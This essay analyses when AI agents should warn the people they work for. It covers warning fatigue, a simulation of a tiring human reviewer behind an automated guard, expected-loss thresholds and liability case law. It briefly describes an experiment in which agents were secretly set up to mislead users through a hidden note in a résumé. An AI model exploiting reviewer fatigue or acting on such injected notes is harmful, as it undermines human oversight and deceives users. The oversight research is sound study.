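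Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything. The reports they collected illustrate this but can't show how often it happens, because people are more likely to post about a lost project than about a session where nothing went wrong. User review was also not the most common factor in the reports. Failures in the software around the model contributed to 218 of them, and the model's own mistakes to 168.

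### Browser warnings and product labels

People often heed computer warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a 2013 field study by Akhawe and Felt, covered more than 25 million security warnings shown during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which concern the encrypted connection to a site. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, similarly reports that Chrome users clicked through a fifth of malware warnings on average.

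Chrome's SSL warnings did much worse, with a click-through rate of 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013). The article quotes the researchers as suggesting that either users were ignoring valid warnings, or Chrome was annoying them with invalid ones and perhaps causing fatigue. The second would be a case of distrust. Either way, the difference between 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome for the same general kind of warning suggests that the number of warnings people see isn't the only factor, though the two browsers may also attract different users.

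The browser figures show that warnings can still work on a very large scale, but they don't show what happens when a browser adds one more, because Akhawe and Felt studied responses to existing warnings. They also recommended that designers limit how many warnings users encounter, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. Users often lose very little by leaving a suspicious website, but refusing an agent's command may stop work they want done.

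An experiment on product labels comes closer to testing the effect of adding text. Magat, Viscusi and Huber (1988), in *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information*, tested 957 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Each shopper had two minutes to examine a bottle of toilet bowl cleaner or insect spray as if about to use it for the first time. An interviewer then took the bottle away and asked what the shopper would tell a friend about using the product.

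The researchers first compared labels with and without text on risks and precautions. For both products, shoppers who saw the text recalled over 50% more risks and precautions. They recalled fewer instructions for use, although the drop was statistically significant only for the insect spray. They recalled more items in total. Magat and colleagues inferred that people's capacity is limited but "somewhat elastic", so a new item doesn't simply push out an old one.

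The second comparison was between two insect spray labels with the same risk information, one of them cluttered with much more detail about how to use the product. With the extra detail, shoppers' total recall of risks and precautions barely changed, but they mentioned more of the ways the spray could hurt someone and fewer of the steps for using it safely. They also recalled fewer of the instructions for use, even though the label contained more of them. Magat and colleagues call these shifts statistically significant, though they fall just short of the usual 95% standard on a two-sided test.

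Neither comparison tests Williams's claim directly. The researchers added a whole block of risk text in the first and usage instructions in the second, but never added just one more warning to a label that already had several. Recall after two minutes in a quiet room also differs from behaviour in a garden weeks later. Still, the clutter result points to a failure that counting warnings would miss. A manager who reads a long message about the migration may remember that it is risky but forget that someone has to save the old contract versions first.

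### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

If attention declines with use, asking a person to check more actions could let more dangerous ones through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this with a simulation. In it, an automatic guard gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions.

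Turan used 125 actions that he had labelled himself, many of them deliberately hard to judge. His simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, each further review lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. If ℓ is the number of reviews and C the capacity, the formula is:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

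With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is fully reliable for 25 reviews, has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action after 50, and is at its least reliable after 65. A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it or because the tired reviewer approved it. Escalating more actions reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
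|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was less safe than escalating 64–72% of them at each capacity that Turan reports. To see why, suppose a reviewer has passed their capacity, is now 80% reliable and still has ten dangerous actions to review before their reliability reaches its floor. One extra review lowers the chance of catching each of those ten by two percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.2 catches. The extra review has an 80% chance of catching the action if it is dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the action is dangerous exceeds 25%.

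Turan says that the result follows from the assumed decline and that nobody fitted the curve to data from real people. The safest share also depends heavily on his set of actions. He counts 83 of the 125, about two-thirds, as dangerous, so a guard that escalates 64% of the set sends the reviewer about as many actions as there are dangerous ones. Dangerous actions are much rarer in ordinary work, as the handful of refusals by OpenAI's reviewing agent suggests. The safest share there would probably be much lower, so an agent's designer shouldn't adopt 64% or 72% as a target.

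Turan acknowledges that it is also generous to assume the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is already below the simulated reviewer's lowest catch rate. If real reviewers perform that badly when fresh, showing them fewer prompts can prevent only a few misses, and making each prompt easier to understand may prevent more.

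The simulation also assumes that a correct warning about a disaster tires the reviewer as much as a false alarm. That is reasonable if reviewers lose attention because of the number of warnings. But if they lose attention because they distrust the warnings, a correct one would make them take the next more seriously. An agent whose warnings were usually right could then send more of them before people stopped reading.

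## How should severity and reversibility decide what is worth a warning?

If people stop reading after too many warnings, an agent needs a way to compare the ones it could give. The six flags about the shared drive differ in how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how much of it the firm could undo. The agent can combine these in a short calculation and weigh the result against the attention the warning would take.

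### A threshold for a single warning

Suppose an agent is about to act and has identified one possible harm. The calculation needs four quantities:

- p is the chance that the harm happens if the agent goes ahead without a warning.
- L is the loss if it happens and nobody repairs anything.
- r is the share of that loss that the principal could recover afterwards, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).
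- c is the cost of the principal's attention, meaning the time it takes to read the warning and decide what to do.

If the agent stays silent, the principal can expect to lose p × L × (1 − r). If the agent warns, the principal pays c. Assume for now that the principal always reads the warning and can then avoid the harm at no further cost. Warning is the cheaper choice whenever

p × L × (1 − r) > c

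The left side is the expected lasting loss, the average loss that remains after any recovery. The table shows this loss for the shared drive, using invented figures and a warning cost, c, of $10. The last column is c divided by L × (1 − r), which is how likely the harm must be to justify a $10 warning.

| Flag | p | L | r | Expected lasting loss | Warning pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
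| 1. Contract history disappears | 0.10 | $20,000 | 0 | $2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2. Personnel folder becomes visible | 0.05 | $30,000 | 0.2 | $1,200 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 3. Client links break | 0.6 | $1,000 | 0.5 | $300 | 1 in 50 |
| 4. Old files go to a 30-day bin | 0.2 | $5,000 | 0.9 | $100 | 1 in 50 |
| 5. Drive is down for two hours | 0.5 | $100 | 0 | $50 | 1 in 10 |
| 6. File dates change | 0.2 | $100 | 0 | $20 | 1 in 10 |

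Here p is the chance of harm, which can be much lower than the chance of the event that causes it. The contract history will certainly disappear, but that harms the firm only if it later needs an earlier version, perhaps in a dispute with a client. The outage is also certain, and p is the chance that someone needs the drive that evening.

The table also shows how reversibility can offset severity. Losing a needed file would cost five times as much as the broken links, but the firm can probably recover the file from the bin, so a warning about either one becomes worthwhile at the same probability, 1 in 50.

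All six flags pass, so the threshold doesn't shorten the list. Raising c wouldn't help much, because at $60 an hour, $10 is already ten minutes of a manager's time, which is generous for reading one line of text. To leave only the contract history and the personnel folder, c would have to reach $300, or five hours of the manager's time for each warning.

The threshold does not limit the total number of warnings because it prices attention as if the firm could always buy more at the same rate. If the agent did 20 jobs like this in a day, it would produce 120 warnings, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. The true cost of a warning must rise as the agent sends more, partly because each one may make the others less effective.

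The assumption that every warning works is also too generous. If q is the chance that a warning leads the principal to avoid the harm, the test becomes q × p × L × (1 − r) > c. Anthropic's testers caught about 14% of dangerous commands. With q at 0.14, the outage warning is worth only $7 and the file dates warning less than $3, so both fail the test. The value of q also drops when the principal already knows about the risk. The contract history warning would still be worth $280, so the agent should give it and try to make it harder to miss.

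### Two older forms of the same calculation

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, used expected utility to decide when software should act on a user's behalf. His test system, LookOut, read messages in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted help scheduling a meeting. Above a certain probability, acting is better than doing nothing. If the software can also ask the user, there are two thresholds, and it should do nothing below the lower one, ask between them, and act above the higher one. Asking always takes a little of the user's attention, but it avoids the greater harm of guessing wrong.

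In Horvitz's model, p is the chance that the user wants the action, but here it is the chance that the action does harm, so the order reverses. The agent should go ahead when p is low, warn when it is in the middle, and change the plan when it is high. The formula above leaves out that last option. If the agent can copy the earlier contract versions for $5 of storage, the copy costs less than a $10 warning. If the copy would cost $500, the firm should probably decide whether to make it, because it knows better than the agent whether anyone will ever need an old draft.

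Signal detection theory deals with the same problem when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for someone trying to spot aircraft on a noisy radar screen. It compares how typical the evidence is of danger with how typical it is of safety. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio, and the best policy is to raise an alarm when

likelihood ratio > (chance of safety ÷ chance of danger) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ net benefit of a true one)

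For the agent, every warning carries a penalty of c, and a true one also prevents a loss of L × (1 − r). With those values, the rule is mathematically the same as the threshold above, provided the agent updates p as it gathers evidence.

Writing the rule this way shows how many false alarms it allows. If one folder in 100 becomes exposed in migrations like this one, and an exposed folder costs the firm $24,000 after recovery, the threshold is 99 × 10 ÷ 23,990, or about 0.04. The agent should therefore warn even when the evidence is 24 times more typical of a safe folder than of an exposed one. A warning that barely meets this threshold would be false 2,399 times out of 2,400.

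That policy is best for a single decision if attention costs $10. Over hundreds of decisions it could be a bad policy, because false alarms make people distrust warnings. The threshold gives sensible answers for severe risks only if c includes the damage a false alarm does to later warnings, and nobody has a good estimate of that damage.

### The rules developers give their agents

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Its developers label each type of action in advance by whether it can be undone. The system asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and automatically runs those that never are, such as scrolling a page. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether the user must approve.

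The labels are a crude version of r with three values, and they leave out p and L, so uploading a lunch menu triggers the same prompt as uploading the payroll. Starting the firm's migration might take a single click, which would go to the language model. The model could recognise the danger to the contract history only if it had the information that the new provider wouldn't keep old versions, and the click wouldn't provide that.

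There is still a good case for a rule that uses only reversibility, because an agent can often look up whether an action is reversible. The storage provider's documentation, for example, will give the length of time the bin keeps files. The chance that the firm will need a particular draft next year is much harder to estimate. The rule will interrupt people over trivial uploads, but it won't fail because someone guessed that chance badly.

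Mozannar and colleagues also had no good way to decide how much weight to give the user's attention. They instruct their agent to try every other route before asking the user for help. They chose that wording by using the system informally, because they had no reliable signal of when an interruption would have been right.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" in which software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any action on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do. Huang and Zhou point out that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Their gate accounts for severity (L) and reversibility (r) but does not separately account for probability (p), so it treats an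 unlikely disaster the same as a likely one.

OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to the full formula. When a user's goals are unclear, it asks an agent to err toward "minimizing expected irreversible costs" from a misunderstanding. An expected cost is a probability multiplied by an amount, so this phrase is p × L × (1 − r) in words. OpenAI doesn't give a value for c, but it says that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train users to approve everything.

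Much of OpenAI's guidance is about changing the inputs before anyone needs a warning. Agents should prefer reversible steps and back up data before irreversible ones, which raises r, and do a trial run where they can, which gives a better estimate of p. They should also prefer steps they can reverse themselves over steps the user would have to reverse. The formula misses that last distinction unless r accounts for the cost of the repair. If the firm can recover all of a $1,000 loss but needs $400 of staff time to do it, r is 0.6 rather than 1.

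In an OpenAI example, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the agent offer to archive the emails instead and to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving removes most of the risk, so the user mainly has to check the newsletters. In another example, an agent booking a trip to London sends one message at the start to get agreement on the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 limit. This can replace a separate approval for each booking.

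These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announce a newer edition on 18 August 2026 and list no change to the guidance on side effects, although they mention a few unspecified small edits. In the notes on the original version of these rules, OpenAI says agents should "minimize and disclose irreversible actions". Disclosure before the action is a warning, so the company expects some warnings even where an agent has already reduced the risk. It also says its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

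### How practitioners judge permissions

People who use coding agents say they apply a similar test. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let it read without changing anything.

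Only 23.4% of respondents would never allow deletion, but 56.1% would never grant root access, which gives an agent control of the whole machine, and 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data. One plausible reason is that a deleted file may have a backup, while the possible damage from root access has no obvious upper limit. Respondents also seem to have recognized that a read-only action can be irreversible, because once someone has read sensitive data, the owner can't take the knowledge back.

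The survey figures cover types of action, and the clearest evidence about reversibility comes from the interviews. One participant was wary of letting an agent delete things, preferred to do it personally, and relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. An agent had once asked this participant for permission to delete the entire C drive. Salerno and colleagues propose that permission prompts show whether and how an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions get a stronger warning or an extra confirmation, but they didn't test this.

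The answers are all self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues recruited people partly through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted users with strong opinions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The survey is better evidence of what practitioners want a warning to tell them than of how they respond to one.

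### Tiers

So far the agent has had only two choices, to warn or to stay silent. With tiers of warnings, it also chooses how prominently to warn. For a severe risk, it interrupts the principal and pauses the task until someone answers. It mentions a lesser risk in a line of the plan, which the principal may not read. It records the least important risks in a log that nobody has to open.

Warning formats differ in cost and in how likely they are to work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a line in the plan costs the firm $1 of attention and works 10% of the time. An interruption costs $100, because the migration has to wait, and works 25% of the time. If V is the expected lasting loss, the line is worth 0.10 × V − 1 and the interruption is worth 0.25 × V − 100. The line is better than no warning when V is above $10, and the interruption is better than the line when V is above $660.

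On these figures, the agent would interrupt the manager only about the contract history and the personnel folder, and put the broken links, the bin, the outage and the file dates in the plan. It would still mention everything, but the plan could become too long to be useful.

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two academic medical centres whose ordering systems used the same service to detect dangerous combinations of drugs. Only one centre displayed the alerts in tiers by severity. Across roughly 71,000 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the centre with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, they complied with 100% and 34%, respectively.

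The 100% figure is weak evidence about attention, because the centre with tiers used hard stops for the most severe combinations, so prescribers couldn't simply override them. For an agent, a hard stop would be closer to a refusal than a warning. The moderately severe alerts are a better comparison. Prescribers complied with 29% of those at the centre with tiers and 10% at the other. But the study was not a randomised trial, and two hospitals can differ in many ways besides how they display alerts.

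A more recent experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), compared warning formats directly. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with AI agents that had secretly been set up to mislead them, for example through a hidden note in a résumé. They randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of warning and later asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

| Warning format | How it appeared | Noticed a risk |
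|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every reply from the agent | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | When output looked suspicious, stopping work until the person acknowledged it | 25.0% |

The disclaimer did clearly worse than the alert, and only 24% of the people who received it noticed it. The gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance. Li and colleagues report conflicting group sizes, about 100 people for each format in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the smaller groups are right, that gap is about three people.

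The alert may have worked because it showed people where to look, rather than because it interrupted them. It appeared only when something looked suspicious, while the reminder accompanied every reply. The experiment also counted "unsure" as noticing a risk, and a dialog box that stops someone's work might well leave them unsure. Every task contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the alert would have made people suspicious of an honest agent.

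The alert helped much more on some tasks than on others. Compared with the disclaimer, it raised the share of people who noticed a risk from 6.3% to 40% for cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for web searches. The share rose only from 7.9% to 15% for travel bookings and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues think this is because a letter or a search result is easy to check, while checking an itinerary takes real work. Each figure comes from a small number of people, but the explanation is plausible. An agent that interrupts the firm about the personnel folder should therefore name the folder, say who could open it, and link to the setting.

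Three-quarters of the people who received the alert still noticed nothing, which strengthens the case for the agent preventing severe harm when it safely can.

### Recovery that expires

The formula uses a single number for r, but the chance of recovery often changes with time. The 30-day bin has an r of 0.9 on the assumption that someone will probably notice a needed file is gone within the month. If the firm only opens those files for an annual audit six months away, r is close to zero and the expected lasting loss rises from $100 to about $1,000. With the invented costs above, that increase would justify an interruption instead of a line in the plan.

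The delay also gives the agent a better time to warn, since moving the files to the bin does no lasting damage until the bin is emptied. By day 25, staff would have had nearly a month to notice which files they need, and the firm could still recover them. Warning them that day would work only if the agent, or some other software, is still running and has a reliable way to reach someone.

Recovery can also get harder as other work builds on the mistake. If the agent sorts the contracts into the wrong folders and then sends clients links to them, putting the files back will break those links. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the final result. Without intermediate checks, an early error can spread and force the user to start again. An agent should therefore estimate r for the time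 when someone is likely to notice the problem, which may be long after the action.

### Messages and disclosures

An agent deciding whether to warn before it sends a message should consider whether the harm would come from a false belief, which someone can correct, or from a disclosure, which nobody can take back. If the agent emails clients the wrong time for a meeting, a correction an hour later repairs nearly all the damage, but a correction repairs almost none if it emails them a salary list. An agent that treated every message as irreversible would interrupt the firm before both emails, while one that relied on being able to send a correction would send the salary list without a warning.

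An agent can disclose sensitive data just by opening a web page. OpenAI lists web requests that contain a user's sensitive data as side effects, even when the agent is only trying to read a page. In one of its examples, a website invites the agent to check a tax credit by putting the user's social security number in the web address. Software that labels actions by type would probably treat opening a page as harmless, although the site would receive the number as soon as the agent loaded the page.

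### Harm to third parties

The formula doesn't specify whose losses belong in L. Most of the $30,000 for the personnel folder is harm to employees whose colleagues might read about their health or pay. If the firm itself would lose only $2,000 and the agent counts only that, the expected lasting loss falls from $1,200 to $80, and the folder drops from second place to fourth, behind the broken links and the bin. An agent that works strictly for its principal's interests could reach that ranking without error.

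OpenAI tells its models to favour approaches that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users. Putting the full $30,000 into L is a reasonable way to follow that instruction, but the formula still assumes that the person who reads the warning will want to prevent the harm. A firm in a hurry might accept a risk that falls mainly on its staff.

Recovery also differs for third parties. Closing the folder may look like a nearly complete repair to the firm, but it does very little for an employee whose file colleagues have already read. The agent should estimate r for the person who would suffer the loss.

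### Poor estimates of p

The chance of harm is usually the hardest input to estimate, but a rough estimate is often enough for the basic threshold. The flag about contract history would still justify a $10 warning if the agent had overestimated p by a factor of nearly 200. The agent only needs to be fairly confident that the chance is above 1 in 2,000, so it doesn't have to know whether it is 10% or 2%.

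Using tiers requires a more precise estimate of p, the chance of harm. With the invented costs above, the personnel folder justifies an interruption only if p is higher than about 2.75%. An agent that estimates 5% will stop the migration, and one that estimates 2% will add a line to the plan. An agent would need records of several hundred similar migrations to tell those two rates apart from experience, and few firms will ever have that many. It would learn more about p by checking the folder's settings before the move.

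The firm could supply some of the numbers, since it knows its contracts and its staff. But people may not be good at writing such rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The policies participants wrote about consequences blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to an automated reviewer. When participants could set standing rules, they chose "ask" for most of them, so they still had to decide while the agent was working.

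## Which risks can an agent leave out because the principal already knows them?

The firm told the agent to delete the old files, so it may learn nothing from a warning that the agent is about to delete them. The calculation so far leaves out this possibility because it counts every flag as new information for the principal. Product liability law has a rule for warnings about what a person already knows, and judges have argued for more than a century about how much the person must know before the rule applies.

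### The obvious-danger rule

In most American states, a seller doesn't have to warn of dangers that are obvious or generally known. *Is There a Risk to Overwarning?*, a practitioner's guide for manufacturers published by In Compliance Magazine, gives the examples of knives that cut, flames that burn and hammers that smash.

One reason for the rule is that the warning would add nothing. New York's highest court said in a 1998 ruling, quoted in a later case on FindLaw, that there should be no liability for failing to warn of a risk that someone "appreciated to the same extent as a warning would have provided". Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, quote the same ruling as giving the other reason, which is that too many warnings drown out the ones about hidden dangers.

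The rule applies however severe the possible injury. Bowbeer and Killoran cite a federal appeals court that excused General Motors from warning people about riding unrestrained in the bed of a pickup truck, although a crash could throw them out. But another federal court they quote said that a manufacturer must still eliminate an obvious danger from the design when that is reasonable, even though it has no duty to inform users of the danger.

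Manufacturers have little reason to rely on the rule that known risks need no warning. The In Compliance Magazine guide reports finding no case in which a court held a warning defective for being too long, and it advises companies to include a warning when in doubt. An agent's developer has more to lose from that policy, because a principal who gets tired of warnings may switch them off.

### Liriano and the safer way

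In 1993, a meat grinder at a grocery store caught the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old employee who had worked there for a week. He lost the hand and part of the forearm. The grinder came with a safety guard, but someone had removed it while the store owned the machine, and there was no warning label about using the grinder only with the guard. Liriano sued the manufacturer, Hobart, which argued that the danger was too obvious to need a warning.

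The federal appeals court that decided the case in 1999 didn't settle whether the danger was obvious. It reasoned in *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (FindLaw) that a warning can tell people either that something is dangerous or that they don't have to take the risk to get what they want. The court compared a "Steep Grade" road sign with one that also directs drivers to a detour. Drivers who can see the hill learn nothing from the first sign, but they may not know about the detour. Similarly, a worker may realise that an unguarded grinder is dangerous without knowing that guards exist or that he can ask for one. The court therefore upheld the jury's verdict against Hobart, which bore only 5% of the companies' share of the liability, with the store bearing the rest.

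Hobart had riveted the guard on, so someone had to destroy the rivets to remove it. Bowbeer and Killoran argue that if Hobart must tell users about a missing guard, it must also tell them about every other part that someone could saw off or alter, and how to recognise the change. They think this duty would be almost endless. They also point out that Liriano couldn't read English, so a written label might not have helped him.

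Their objection is strong against labels, because a manufacturer can't predict which part will be missing decades later. An agent knows what it is about to do, so it can limit its warning to the alternatives available for that job. But there are usually several, and listing them all would make the warning long again. An alternative belongs in a warning only if the principal could realistically choose it and it would noticeably reduce the harm.

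A similar New York case had the opposite result. New York Appellate Digest's *Distributor's and Seller's Motions for Summary Judgment* describes a man who lost several fingers when he reached into a running meat grinder to remove a piece of cheese. The court held that the danger was open and obvious, and his claims against the companies that sold the machine failed. The two results can be reconciled because the safer way in the second case was to turn the machine off first, which most people know to do without a label.

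### Knowing a risk and having it in mind

A principal can know about a risk in general without thinking of it when it matters. A manager may know that migrations sometimes lose data but not think of the contracts on the evening of the migration. Even a manager who does think of them may not know that someone could export their earlier versions first. A warning can remind the manager of the risk or tell them about the precaution, so the agent shouldn't leave it out merely because the manager knows that migrations are risky.

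The reason to leave out a warning is strongest when the person has that particular danger in mind at the time. In another New York case on FindLaw, a man admitted that he was fully aware of some workers' legs as he stepped over them, so a warning that they were there would have added nothing to what he knew.

A familiar danger can be much harder to notice in a particular place. In a decision published by the New York Courts (2017), a pedestrian complained about a speed bump in the same colour as the crosswalk markings. The judges refused to rule that the bump was open and obvious as a matter of law, even though everyone knows that people can trip on speed bumps. SGR Law's *Were Gym Operators Liable for Injury?* explains that a hazard people would ordinarily see can also become a trap when something hides it or distracts them.

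General knowledge of a risk is sometimes enough, though. In *Hood v. Ryobi*, which Open Casebook's *Class 10* reproduces, Wilson Hood took the guards off his new saw despite at least seven warnings on the saw and in its manual. He thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade. About twenty minutes later the blade flew off, cut off part of his thumb and gashed his leg. He argued that the warnings should have mentioned the blade could come loose. The court disagreed, because he would have avoided the injury by following the warnings he had.

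*Hood* suggests that an agent can leave out a warning if the principal could prevent the harm by acting on what it already knows. Hood could have prevented the harm by leaving the guards on. The manager knows vaguely that migrations lose data, but not which data to save or how, so the agent should still warn the manager.

### Adding the principal's knowledge to the threshold

The threshold can take this into account with one more factor, k, the chance that the flag tells the principal something it has not yet taken into account. The agent should warn when

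k × p × L × (1 − r) > c

As before, p × L × (1 − r) is the expected lasting loss and c is the cost of attention. The chance that a warning works, q, already accounted for what the principal knows. This version treats that knowledge separately and assumes that the firm will act on any warning that tells it something new. The values of k below are invented, as are the losses, and c is again $10.

| Flag | Expected lasting loss | k | Value of the warning | Agent can omit it if k is no higher than |
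|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contract history disappears | $2,000 | 0.9 | $1,800 | 1 in 200 |
| 2. Personnel folder becomes visible | $1,200 | 0.9 | $1,080 | 1 in 120 |
| 3. Client links break | $300 | 0.8 | $240 | 1 in 30 |
| 4. Old files go to a 30-day bin | $100 | 0.1 | $10 | 1 in 10 |
| 5. Drive is down for two hours | $50 | 0.5 | $25 | 1 in 5 |
| 6. File dates change | $20 | 1 | $20 | 1 in 2 |

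The warning about the bin no longer does more good than harm, so the agent drops it. The firm asked for the deletion and has presumably accepted that the files will go, which is why k is so low. The changed file dates would do less damage than the bin, but the agent still flags them because probably nobody at the firm has thought of them.

The warning about the bin only just fails the test, and it would have stayed in if k were 0.11. For the severe risks, the result hardly depends on the estimate. The agent could leave out the contract history only if it were at least 99.5% sure that the firm had already taken the loss into account. The formula is therefore more cautious than the obvious-danger rule, which lets a court excuse a failure to warn of a fatal risk if it decides the risk is obvious.

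The chance k that a warning gives the firm new information also depends on its content, as *Liriano* suggests. The firm probably expects some downtime during a migration, so k for the outage is 0.5. If the agent can add that running the migration on Saturday would avoid the problem, k might rise to 0.9, and the warning would be worth $45 instead of $25.

### Using what the principal has already said

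An agent can best estimate k from what the principal has told it. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tests a similar use of memory, for questions rather than warnings. Before an agent asked a simulated customer a question, a second call to the same language model reviewed the question and could approve it, replace it with a better one or block it. The reviewer had a verbatim copy of the customer's request and answers, and a separate summary of the task that included the agent's tool results.

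With the same cap on the number of questions, this review reduced the burden on the user's attention by about 13%, averaged over eight models and four customer-service settings. The burden measure counts each question and adds a penalty if another model rates it hard to read or not worth asking. The review removed 20% of the questions that the rating model scored poorly but only 5% of those it scored highly. Agents' task scores fell by less than one point out of 100, about what *Ask Less, Ask Better* would predict from asking fewer questions.

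Review without the stored memory made the agents slightly worse. They scored 0.7 points lower on their tasks and asked slightly less valuable questions than agents that had no reviewer but used the same amount of attention. The reviewer also used extra computation. It could see only recent parts of the conversation, so it could miss an answer the customer had given earlier. In a follow-up test with GPT-6 Astra on telecom support, 36% of its questions about the phone line were repeats when the reviewer had no memory. Showing the reviewer more of the conversation cut that to 18%, and storing the customer's answers cut it to 1%.

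In the shopping task, a simulated shopper would ask for something like "milks & creams" and leave out about seven requirements, such as package size or a price limit. Even with memory, the reviewer often blocked questions about these requirements because it mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's known preferences. A page that lists the available waist sizes, for example, doesn't show which size the shopper wants. Agents with the reviewer learned 22.6% of the missing requirements, compared with 28.3% without it. Part of that drop came from asking fewer questions, but agents with the reviewer still learned 2.9 percentage points less when the researchers compared agents that asked equally often.

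The researchers then required the reviewer to justify each block by citing an earlier answer from the shopper, naming a tool that had returned the answer, or explaining why no answer would change what the agent did. On three models, the share of requirements that agents learned rose from 27.9% to 33.2%, and their task scores rose from 40.0 to 45.2. But in development runs on retail customer service, the rule appeared to lower scores by 9.4 points, although the uncertainty range included no effect. The researchers therefore used the rule only for shopping.

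An agent deciding whether to warn has to work out what the principal already knows, and it could mistake access to information for knowledge of it. Suppose a firm is moving its files to a new storage provider whose terms say that old versions won't transfer. Someone at the firm may have accepted those terms, but that doesn't show that anyone read them.

For a severe risk, the agent should therefore assume the principal knows only if it can point to something they said or did that shows they know about that particular risk. A message such as "we have our own copies of the old contract drafts" would count. For the outage or the file dates, a reasonable guess is enough, because a mistake would do little harm. The experiment supports this rule only indirectly, since it tested neither warnings nor real users.

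### Asking the principal in advance

An agent could also ask people which risks they want to hear about. In *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017) did this with Dutch general practitioners before a planned reminder system went live, asking about 20 rules on medication for older patients. Of the 43 doctors they invited in 2011, 28 answered for at least one rule and 20 for every rule.

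In 90% of answers, the doctors agreed that the rule was minimal care that every general practitioner should know. Yet for 17 of the 20 rules, more than half of the doctors wanted a reminder. An agent that set k close to zero for anything a competent doctor knows would have omitted these reminders.

The doctors' reasons are consistent with a difference between knowing something and having it in mind. When they wanted a reminder, they said in 60% of their answers that they might forget, and in 34% that they often didn't realise a patient met the conditions. When they declined one, they said in about 60% of their answers that they could easily recognise when the treatment was needed, and in 28% that the reminder might be useful to others.

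But people may overestimate their own memory. In an interview before the survey, one participant said they didn't need a reminder because they didn't forget, then added that forgetting did happen in their practice. The doctors also tended to decline reminders for rules they thought they rarely followed. Medlock and colleagues suggest the doctors may have disagreed with those rules.

The doctors worried about interruptions but chose pop-ups or other interrupting formats in 54% of answers and quieter formats in 35%. Medlock and colleagues think the doctors may have considered each alert in isolation. A firm that reviews a list of risks one at a time could make the same mistake and ask to hear about nearly all of them. Its answers would help the agent estimate k, but they wouldn't show how many warnings the firm would read.

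### When old knowledge is not enough

What the principal knows can go out of date. If an administrator has shortened the bin's storage period from 30 days to seven since the firm last used it, the firm's old knowledge may mislead it. The agent may also learn of the annual audit mentioned earlier, which raises the expected lasting loss to about $1,000. Even with k at 0.1, the warning would then be worth $100, and k should probably rise too, because whoever ordered the deletion may not have thought of the audit. When an agent omits a warning, it should record its reason for thinking the principal knows the risk, and check before the next job that the reason still holds.

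A principal who is new to the work may not know the risks that everyone else knows. The *Liriano* opinion retells an 1898 case in which a pedestrian, Lorenzo, fell into a coal hole beside a Boston street. Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, thought a heap of coal nearby was warning enough, because people in Boston knew it could mean an open coal hole. A dissenting judge replied that it was dark, the street was crowded, and Lorenzo had just come from Spain and had never seen anyone put coal into a cellar that way. According to FindLaw, later courts have largely followed the dissent.

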